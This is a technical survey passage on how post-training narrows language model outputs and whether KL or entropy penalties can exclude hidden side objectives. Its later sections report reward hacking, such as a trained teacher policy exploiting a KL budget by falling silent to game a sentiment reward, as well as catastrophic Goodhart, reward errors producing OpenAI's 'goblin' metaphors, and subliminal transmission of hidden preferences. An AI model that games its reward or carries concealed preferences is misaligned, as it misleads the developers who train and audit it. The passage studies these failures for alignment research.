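The Olmo 3 study does not test either choice, because its reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty. During that stage, diversity rose slightly in the Think line and fell slightly in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty let the Think model recover responses that earlier stages had suppressed. The recovery was small, and confirming this explanation would require a matched run with a penalty.

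The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty need not destroy diversity. But the RL-Zero models also changed less in ability than the final Think model did. Their accuracy on school mathematics problems was 50–61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model.

On a coding test, one RL-Zero model's single-attempt success rate rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. The average embedding distance between its programs rose from 0.41 to 0.44, so by this measure its programs overall had not become less diverse. Among correct programs, however, the distance fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

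### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Karouzos and colleagues separated errors from correct outputs on six tasks with checkable results. The table gives the embedding distances, and its last column shows the fall in distance among correct outputs divided by the fall among all outputs. A low figure means that most of the lost diversity consisted of errors.

| Task | All outputs, base → Instruct | Correct outputs, base → Instruct | Ratio of the two falls |
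|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Writing functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

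The paper's summary gives somewhat different shares: 83% for precise instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for basic programming and less than 10% for writing functions. In both sets of figures, the share depends heavily on the task.

The comparison may understate how much training narrows the range of correct outputs. It only includes prompts with at least two correct outputs, and the base model produces that many mainly on easier problems. These may have fewer distinct solutions than the harder problems that only the trained model solves.

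Similarity among correct answers limits the value of drawing more samples. On the school mathematics problems, voting (choosing the most common of 16 answers) raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4. Much of this difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of the algebra problems. The one with about twice the embedding distance among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

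### Removing the chain of thought

The Think models write a chain of thought before each response, and this format might itself make their responses similar. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty chain of thought so that the models answered immediately. They report that diversity did not recover and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights.

Their results support this for most tasks but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 without the chain of thought, close to the base model's 0.35. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model.

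The summaries became more varied but worse. The share that a judge preferred to human-written references fell from 38% to 13% for the Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for the news articles. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore consist of errors, but the claim that diversity never returns is too strong.

### Annotators who prefer familiar text

Preference data can also make a model's outputs less diverse. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text and that this "typicality bias" plays a central role in mode collapse. Skobelev and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even between responses matched for correctness. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn the bias.

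The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality plus a small bonus of ε log π₀(y) for familiar text. The target distribution becomes

π*(y) = π₀(y)^(1 + ε/β) × exp(quality(y)/β) / Z

With any positive ε, common answers become more likely relative to equally good rare ones. In the free-afternoon example, if the model answers with a single letter and all four suggestions are equally good, setting ε and β both to 0.1 makes the formula square the reference probabilities. The museum's share rises from 60% to 83%, and the effective number of meanings falls from 2.8 to 1.7. If β is 0.01 instead, the museum's share rises to 99.99%.

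Training noise or unequal updates can also narrow a policy's outputs, but in this case even a perfectly optimised policy would be narrow. The KL penalty does not distinguish the biased bonus for familiar text from any other part of the reward.

The paper's remedy is to prompt the model for several answers with their probabilities, without changing its weights. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this prompt with a plain request for many answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 87% when asked for probabilities and 93% with the plain request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage was 94% and 92%, respectively. Either prompt gives a user variety within one response, but neither changes how often the model gives each answer to an ordinary request.

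### Learning from one's own correct answers

Self-distillation is a newer method in which a model learns from a slowly updated copy of itself. The model samples several answers to a question, and a checker identifies the correct ones. The copy is given one correct answer as a demonstration, and the original learns to match the copy's token probabilities. This gives feedback on every token, whereas an ordinary checker gives one score for the whole answer.

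Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that the best policy under this method can itself be narrower than the reference model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by

exp( average of log [π₀(y | demonstration) / π₀(y)] / (1 + β) )

where the average runs over the demonstrations. An answer gains if the demonstrations tend to make it more likely. Common answers supply most of the demonstrations, so they usually gain the most.

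Suppose a checker accepts only cooking (C) and calling a friend (D), which the reference model suggests 10% and 5% of the time, so two thirds of the demonstrations are C. Suppose also that each demonstration raises the probability of the suggestion it contains to 80% and leaves the other accepted suggestion unchanged. With β near zero, the odds of C over D rise from 2 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. If the next demonstrations follow these new odds, the best policy's odds rise to 5 to 1. Under an ordinary pass/fail reward, the best policy would have kept the odds at 2 to 1.

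For fixed demonstrations, a large enough β brings the odds back towards 2 to 1. But when the demonstrations come from the model as it trains, the feedback can outweigh the penalty. In a toy experiment with two equally rewarded groups of actions, self-distillation collapsed onto one group at every β the researchers tried. GRPO covered both groups whenever β was above zero.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through small networks of named objects, in which different routes passed through different categories, such as birds or fruit. All their methods used a KL penalty. Self-distillation did well on a single attempt, but it solved few additional problems with further attempts, and its paths covered the fewest categories. It failed entirely on networks where missing links blocked some routes. Adding a reward for using different categories made GRPO's paths considerably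 more varied. On multiple-choice science questions, self-distillation again beat GRPO on single attempts but gained less from repeated ones.

### Similar answers from different companies

Switching to another model may not help a user who finds one model repetitive. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a dataset of 26,000 real questions that allow many reasonable answers. According to The Decoder, it found that individual models repeat themselves and that models from different companies give very similar answers, sometimes with identical phrases.

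The identity for pooled entropy also applies here, with models in place of prompts. Suppose one model always recommends the museum and another always recommends the park. Each has zero semantic entropy, but a user who consults both gets two different suggestions. If both models always recommend the museum, the user gets only one. Entropy and KL terms act on one policy at a time, so neither term in its usual form rewards a model for differing from its competitors.

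Training on other models' outputs could contribute to this similarity. The Think line of Olmo 3 was trained on outputs from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and any other model trained on outputs from the same two models would share some of the same patterns. Shared pretraining data and annotators' common tastes could also contribute, and the similarity alone does not show which cause matters most.

### When narrowing helps

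Most of these studies compare all outputs, but users gain little from variety among bad ones. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "effective semantic diversity", the diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the paper shows that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs.

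Preference training can increase the number of distinct good outputs even when it makes good outputs more alike. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, of which four are good, each with a different plot. After preference training, all 16 are good but they share six plots. The user can now choose from six good plots instead of four, but two randomly chosen good stories are more likely to have the same plot, so the average distance between good outputs could fall. The number of distinct good outputs should matter more to someone who wants a few usable ideas, but someone who reads many outputs will notice the repetition.

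Narrowing is useful when it removes errors, as most of it did when the Instruct model wrote functions. It does little harm when a question has one right answer and the user needs only that answer. Losing alternative methods matters more on hard problems, because a model that always tries the same approach gains little from another attempt.

Consistency also doesn't help when the common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers lowered the Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. This also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so post-training did not create the problem.

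Narrowing is hardest to justify for stories and for questions on which people reasonably disagree. On prompts about contested topics, the embedding distance between responses fell by 78% in both the Think and the Instruct lines. The Think model's responses still contradicted each other more than they agreed, but the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected several viewpoints or incoherence, and their measures do not show which viewpoints disappeared.

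## Whether entropy or KL penalties can rule out a hidden objective

A side objective is something a policy favours among outputs that the training reward rates as equally or almost equally good. Suppose a user asks which kettle to buy, ten brands are equally good, and the reward is 1 for recommending any of them. A policy that always recommends one brand, Alder, earns the same reward as one that picks a brand at random. This preference is hidden only in the sense that the reward does not reveal it, and it need not involve a plan or an intention.

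### The argument from entropy

Entropy bonuses act on choices that the reward leaves open, so they might seem to remove side objectives automatically. The argument goes like this:

1. A side objective that costs no reward needs freedom among acceptable outputs.
2. An entropy bonus fills that freedom with randomness.
3. A random choice favours nothing, so no side objective is left.

The first step is sound. The second step holds at the exact optimum, where equally rewarded outputs are equally likely. But this applies to strings, not brands, so a brand that can be recommended in more wordings gets recommended more often.

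A trained policy may also be far from the optimum, and its randomness may be in its wording. Four free choices between two synonyms add 2.8 nats of entropy, more than the 2.3 nats lost in going from ten brands to one.

The third step fails because a choice can be random in one respect and fixed in another. A policy could choose evenly among the ten brands but always recommend the most expensive kettle each one makes. Its semantic entropy over brands would still be at its maximum.

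A small difference in reward can also outweigh the entropy bonus. With α = 0.001, always recommending one brand instead of choosing evenly among them lowers the bonus by 0.0023. If the reward model mistakenly scores Alder 0.005 higher than the others, always recommending Alder raises the average reward by 0.0045, so the biased policy has the higher objective.

### The argument from KL

The corresponding argument for KL is that the penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model with no side objective, so the policy should not have one either. Its weak point is that it depends on what "close" means.

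Suppose we rank the reference model's acceptable outputs by how well they serve some side objective. A policy that writes only from the best tenth, in the same proportions as the reference model, makes each of those outputs ten times as likely. As in the calculation for collapse, this adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence. Writing only from the best hundredth adds 4.6 nats. If only half of the reference model's outputs were acceptable, removing the others would add another 0.7 nats.

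These amounts allow a lot of influence. If acceptable outputs' scores on the side objective follow a bell curve, the best tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than 96% of acceptable outputs, and the best hundredth average 2.67.

At β = 0.001, the penalty for choosing from the best tenth is 0.0023 units of reward. A very tight hard cap on KL protects much better. With a cap of 0.02 nats on this prompt, the share of recommendations for Alder could rise from 10% to at most about 16.5%. But a cap that tight would also prevent most of the changes developers want from training.

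### What the KL penalty does protect

At the exact optimum, equally rewarded outputs keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so the KL penalty creates no new preference between them. The penalty also discourages new side objectives, because pursuing one would increase the divergence from the reference model without increasing the reward.

This requires exactly equal rewards. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the ratio formula to explain the harm reward errors can cause. When the reference model makes two outputs equally likely, the best policy under the penalty favours the one with the higher learned reward, even if that output is worse or the two are equally good and their scores differ only slightly. An error of 0.005 at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. The table shows how often the best policy would recommend Alder if the reference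 model chose evenly among the ten brands.

| β | Odds of Alder over any other brand | Share of recommendations for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 to 1 | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.6 to 1 | 15.5% |
| 0.001 | 148 to 1 | 94% |

A person comparing two answers would hardly notice a quality difference of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward model could easily make errors of that size for an irrelevant reason, such as the length of a brand's name.

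A KL penalty doesn't penalize a preference that the reference model already has, because keeping it adds nothing to the divergence. Training can also introduce a preference that is in neither the reward nor the reference model. In a few of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, the trained model settled on the number that the original model chose less often.

The KL penalty can still help against reward errors. In experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but the policy trained on a reward model designed to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses did better without the penalty. The penalty seems to have compensated for large errors on unusual text, and correcting the reward made it unnecessary. Neither result shows whether small preferences among good answers survived.

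### When reward errors have heavy tails

Reward errors can also be very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty still leads to good outcomes in that case. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true usefulness of an output and X is the error. The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero.

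If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t. Each of these rewards exceeds t, so the change adds at least about c to the average, while the policy rarely departs from the reference model's behavior.

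The figures below use this construction with c = 10. The chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the heavy tail and e^(−t) under the light one.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, as the threshold rises, the same gain in average reward comes to require almost no KL divergence from the reference model. If usefulness has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference model can be only slightly more useful than it, even though the policy's average reward is much higher.

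Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy becomes arbitrarily useful as β shrinks if the error and the true usefulness are independent, both have light tails, and usefulness has no upper limit. They find the same difference between heavy and light tails when they replace the KL penalty with selection of outputs above a reward threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL.

But even the favourable result doesn't rule out a side objective, because that result is only about average usefulness. If all ten kettle brands are equally good, a policy that always recommends Alder is as useful as one that varies its recommendation.

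Independence is also a strong condition. In one of the paper's counterexamples, true usefulness follows a bell curve. The error averages zero at every level of usefulness, but it is large for mediocre outputs and absent for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores leaves average usefulness no better than it was at the start.

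The heavy-tailed theorem proves that the harmful policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could still increase usefulness. They also say that a bounded reward prevents the problem. RLVR's pass/fail rewards are bounded, but they leave a model largely free to pursue side objectives when choosing among correct answers.

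### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for the random tokens were light-tailed.

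Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these models, though they could not search every sequence and other reward models might behave differently.

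A reward model can be unsafe to optimise even if its errors have a light tail. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n sampling can do worse than random choice when the errors are normally distributed but vary most for bad answers. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. Good answers are more common among those that score above 1, but among those that score above 6, there are about 4,700 bad answers for every good one.

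Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, all in programming, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. With Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than taking a single sample.

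Correctness labels were needed to predict where selecting from fewer samples would help, because the spread of the highest scores alone did not predict it. Failures among the highest-scoring samples were uncommon in this test, but a score distribution that looks light-tailed is weak evidence that they are absent. The test also covers only correctness, so a reward model could pass it while scoring one kind of correct answer above others.

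### Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

One proposed response to catastrophic Goodhart is to replace KL with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*). KL averages the logarithm of π/π₀ over the policy's outputs. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm, so a few outputs with very large ratios can dominate it.

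In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 11.5 nats at the first threshold to 16.1 at the second, while KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0024. A penalty on the order-2 divergence therefore grows as the exploit becomes more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in reward for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, but not power laws such as 1/t³.

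To test the idea, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on scores from a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger reward model. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitudes to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, because ordinary open reward models usually look light-tailed. With a KL penalty, the training score kept rising while the larger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the larger reward model's score typically rose and levelled off.

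Penalising extreme probability ratios with a Rényi divergence does not address the selection argument, because selection can keep every ratio moderate. A policy that writes only from the best tenth of acceptable outputs makes each of them exactly ten times as likely, so the Rényi divergence is 2.3 nats at every order.

A chi-squared penalty offers some protection against small reward errors. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report an argument by Huang and colleagues that KL can be too weak to prevent reward hacking. A chi-squared penalty reweights the reference model linearly in the reward instead of exponentially. With a reward error of 0.005 and a penalty weight of 0.001, the best policy would recommend Alder 32.5% of the time under chi-squared and 94% under KL. Part of this gap arises because chi-squared is about twice as large as KL for small changes, but doubling the KL weight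 would still allow 58%. Linear reweighting also leaves the reference model's own preferences in place.

### A reference model that only imitates

So far we have treated the reference model as trustworthy. In practice it is a prediction of what trustworthy people would write, and *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to the people. Suppose human advisers never recommend a certain product, but a model trained to imitate them recommends it once in a thousand answers. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the advisers.

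Good imitators make errors of this kind because they cannot be certain about situations they have not seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. They prove that after an event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends only on how briefly one can describe the event, the reward and one further number.

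For each hypothesis about the demonstrators, the proof constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until the new event and then predicts that they maximise reward, so no earlier data can distinguish the two. The twin's program is slightly longer, so the imitator must give it some weight. If the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, that weight is at least about one-millionth of the original's. A policy can then behave like the twin indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

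More training data barely helps. The simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex to describe as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They trained a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the base model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small classifier. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the software limited the policy's total KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

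With 20 nats of divergence, the policy learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less reliably.

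GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the trained policy's 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, empty replies became no less frequent. A low average divergence per token therefore did not mean that behaviour had changed little.

Ten nats corresponds to a frequency of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even that share of real conversations of this kind. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from the model of that behaviour. But the reward favoured silence, so silence was not a side objective, and they acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the whole theorem. It shows that a policy can use a modest KL budget to move a language model into a simple pattern that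 its human demonstrators would rarely produce.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses assign probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0% to an action, the imitator gives it 0%. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

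If the true description of the demonstrators is among the hypotheses, a policy within b nats of this imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrators, because lowering a reference probability can only raise the KL divergence. Nobody has tested the remedy on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. The imitator would also reproduce the demonstrators' preferences, so if they mostly recommended Alder, the policy could too.

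### Preferences that ordinary statistics miss

A harmless preference in OpenAI's models shows how a small reward error can go unnoticed. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to training for a "Nerdy" personality, when developers unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The problem did not show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric.

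Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of these mentions, so its rate per response was about 78 times that of all other responses. A feedback loop in training also spread the habit to other modes. The reward scored some metaphors higher than others that were equally good from a user's point of view. People eventually noticed because "goblin" is a conspicuous word, but a similar preference for one ordinary kettle brand would be much harder to spot.

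Training data can also transmit a preference without mentioning it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher model told to love a particular animal writes sequences of numbers. Researchers remove anything that isn't a number and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the same one. No partition of the sequences by apparent meaning would reveal the preference.

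Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this effect is fragile in open models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1. However, Cloud and colleagues had found it consistently in OpenAI models whose fine-tuning procedure is not public.

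The preference also depended heavily on context. At one LoRA setting, a Qwen model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training and 50% after training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. The 50% figure was measured with the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training. The figure was 13% with no system prompt and 20% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Auditors who used only one of these prompts could badly misjudge the preference.

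These experiments used supervised fine-tuning without an entropy or KL term, so they don't test either. But a KL divergence measured on number sequences would be weak evidence of how a model answers questions about animals. If developers then used the student as the reference model for reinforcement learning, a KL penalty would help preserve its preference for wolves.

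## Rewards and constraints defined over meaning

A developer who has a meaning partition can compute a KL penalty or an entropy bonus from the probabilities of meanings instead of outputs. For the KL penalty, this changes less than one might expect. If the reward depends only on meaning, the objective becomes

maximise Σ P(m) r(m) − β KL(P‖P₀)

where P and P₀ are the distributions over meanings under the policy and the reference model. The best distribution over meanings is exactly the same as under the ordinary penalty. At β = 0.01, the museum still gets 99.7% of the free-afternoon suggestions. The only difference is that the ordinary penalty also keeps the reference model's wording for each meaning, while the new one leaves wording free, so developers would need something else to keep the text coherent.

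Defining the divergence over meanings instead of outputs helps more when the divergence has a hard cap. With a cap of 0.1 nats on the divergence over meanings, the museum's share cannot exceed 81%, but training can change wording, format and length freely. The same cap on the divergence over outputs also keeps the museum's share to 81%, but it blocks most of those changes. However, a cap over meanings protects only the partition used to compute it, while a cap over outputs protects every partition.

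### An entropy bonus on meanings

Moving the entropy bonus changes the best policy itself. The objective and its solution are

maximise Σ P(m) r(m) + α H(P)

P*(m) = exp(r(m)/α) / Z

The number of phrasings no longer affects a meaning's probability. Two equally good meanings with 10 and 1,000 phrasings now get half the probability each, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus would give them 1% and 99%. The reference model's probabilities no longer matter either, so equally good meanings are equally likely even if the reference model strongly favoured one.

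The effect of the bonus is still sensitive to small differences in reward. With free-afternoon rewards of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.70, the best policy has 2.9 effective meanings at α = 0.05 but only 1.04 at α = 0.01.

The partition removes the advantage of meanings with many phrasings, but bad meanings still count towards semantic entropy, and enough of them can outweigh the good ones. Suppose four suggestions have a reward of 1 and a million irrelevant ones have a reward of 0. The best policy gives a good suggestion only 8% of the time at α = 0.1, but 99.95% of the time at α = 0.05.

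Training can apply the bonus by adding −α log P(m) to the reward of every output with meaning m. If six of eight sampled suggestions are the museum and one is the park, each museum suggestion gets a bonus of 0.29α and the park suggestion gets 2.08α. IPS-GRPO also rewards rarer meanings more, whereas MARA rewards rarer outputs more, even when their meaning is common.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

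Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use a product instead of a sum. Their method, DARLING, works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A trained classifier judges which responses are equivalent and groups them.
3. Each response gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other responses that differ from it.
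4. The software multiplies this score by the response's quality reward and updates the policy with GRPO.

With four responses, two of them equivalent, the matching pair score 2/3 each and the other two score 1.

The product makes the policy far less sensitive to small reward differences. An output with meaning m differs in meaning from an average share 1 − P(m) of the others, so its expected reward is r(m) × (1 − P(m)). Without the KL penalty, training settles when every meaning in use has the same expected reward. The table compares the result with those of the two additive objectives in the free-afternoon example.

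| Suggestion | Reward | KL penalty, β = 0.01 | Semantic entropy bonus, α = 0.01 | Quality × diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, museum | 0.80 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 31% |
| B, park | 0.75 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 26% |
| C, cooking | 0.70 | 0.0008% | 0.005% | 21% |
| D, calling a friend | 0.70 | 0.0004% | 0.005% | 21% |
| Effective number of meanings | | 1.02 | 1.04 | 3.9 |

In the last column, every suggestion earns 0.55, so the policy would drop any suggestion with a reward below that. An irrelevant answer with a reward of 0 earns nothing, however unusual it is.

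That threshold depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward would not change which answers are better, but it would lower the threshold from 0.55 to 0.30 on the original scale. Rewards learned from human comparisons have no natural zero, so a developer has to choose one. If rewards were negative, the product would decrease as diversity increased.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts. In the table, the win rate comes from AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4o to compare a model's responses with those of a fixed competitor, and the last column counts distinct answers on *NoveltyBench*. "Rescaling" means dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, as GRPO usually does. DARLING omits this step because it magnifies tiny, noisy differences in reward.

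| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaling | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING with rescaling | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Compared with GRPO without rescaling, which is the fairest baseline, DARLING improves quality modestly and diversity by a large margin. DARLING kept all the variety of the original model, while GRPO lost more than half of it. The larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced 2.95 distinct answers before training, 2.31 after GRPO and 4.26 after DARLING.

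The count of distinct answers is not fully independent evidence, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements as the *NoveltyBench* classifier. Their mathematics results avoid this problem. Across four competitions, Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DARLING had an average pass@1 of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and an average pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. These figures measure how many problems the model solved, not how many methods it used, but the larger gain at 128 attempts is consistent with the model trying more approaches.

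### Bonuses for rare answers

Training on some questions can reduce the variety of answers to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* compared the answers that models produced during GRPO training with an equal number from the untrained models. The models in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the untrained models. They also tried fewer different answers on questions they had not yet solved. Every attempt on those questions had failed, so the reward gave no direction there, and the loss of variety must have spread from the solved questions.

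Even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. This makes it practical to count the number of times, N, that the model has given each answer and add a bonus of 1/√N. The researchers did not apply the bonus when updating on the final answer's tokens, because the model could then earn it by leaving its reasoning unchanged and writing an unusual number at the end.

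This simple bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not consistently help on test questions. The researchers suspect that repeatedly giving the same wrong answers hurt. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times and a negative one after that.

A bonus for answers that were rare in the past does not guarantee variety within a batch, because a model could in principle fill the whole batch with whichever answer it had given least often so far. A second method therefore penalises each answer by the share of the current batch that matches it, which lowers the collision probability. The table shows the number of different answers in a batch of eight.

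| Training | Solved questions | Unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Past-count bonus with constant | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Batch penalty | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The batch penalty added variety only where the model still needed to search. This matters because each question has one right answer, so any other answer is wrong. Both methods outperformed GRPO at nearly every number of attempts.

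The paper also proves when counting answers is enough. In a simplified problem where K lines of reasoning lead to only m answers, learning can take about K attempts, however small m is. The number of attempts depends on m rather than K only if learning about one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer.

### Ordering the training data

Semantic entropy can also guide training without being a reward. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) compute the semantic entropy of the initial model's final answers to each training question. Their method, SENT, then trains on the questions in order of increasing entropy, which serves as a measure of difficulty. This order is meant to avoid the abrupt updates that hard questions might cause early in training.

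The entropies are fixed before training starts, so the policy gains nothing by becoming more varied. Ordering the data therefore changes the path of training but not the best policy. SENT also adds a KL penalty on low-entropy tokens. This penalty does act on the policy, but it does not distinguish wording from meaning. The researchers report that SENT produced better reasoning than other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks.

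Low semantic entropy doesn't always mean that a question is easy. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, its semantic entropy on that question is zero, so SENT would put the question among the easiest.

### Scoring a whole set

Some methods reward a set of responses without first sorting them into groups. *DRAGON* (2025), which trains diffusion models, uses the Vendi score of each training batch as a reward. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) embeds the responses, builds a matrix of their similarities and rewards the logarithm of its determinant. The determinant is the squared volume spanned by the embeddings, so it approaches zero when any response is nearly a copy of another.

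The determinant detects clusters that an average distance misses. In the earlier example, the two museum suggestions had a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the walk in the park. The three suggestions have a mean distance of 0.57 and a determinant of 0.18. Three suggestions that are all 0.57 apart have the same mean distance but a determinant of 0.60.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training models to recommend a city to visit, then sampling each model 100 times.

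| Training reward | Cities recommended | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Quality and mean distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

With mean distance, two cities made up 85% of the recommendations. The determinant gave the widest range, although its recommendations were far from even.

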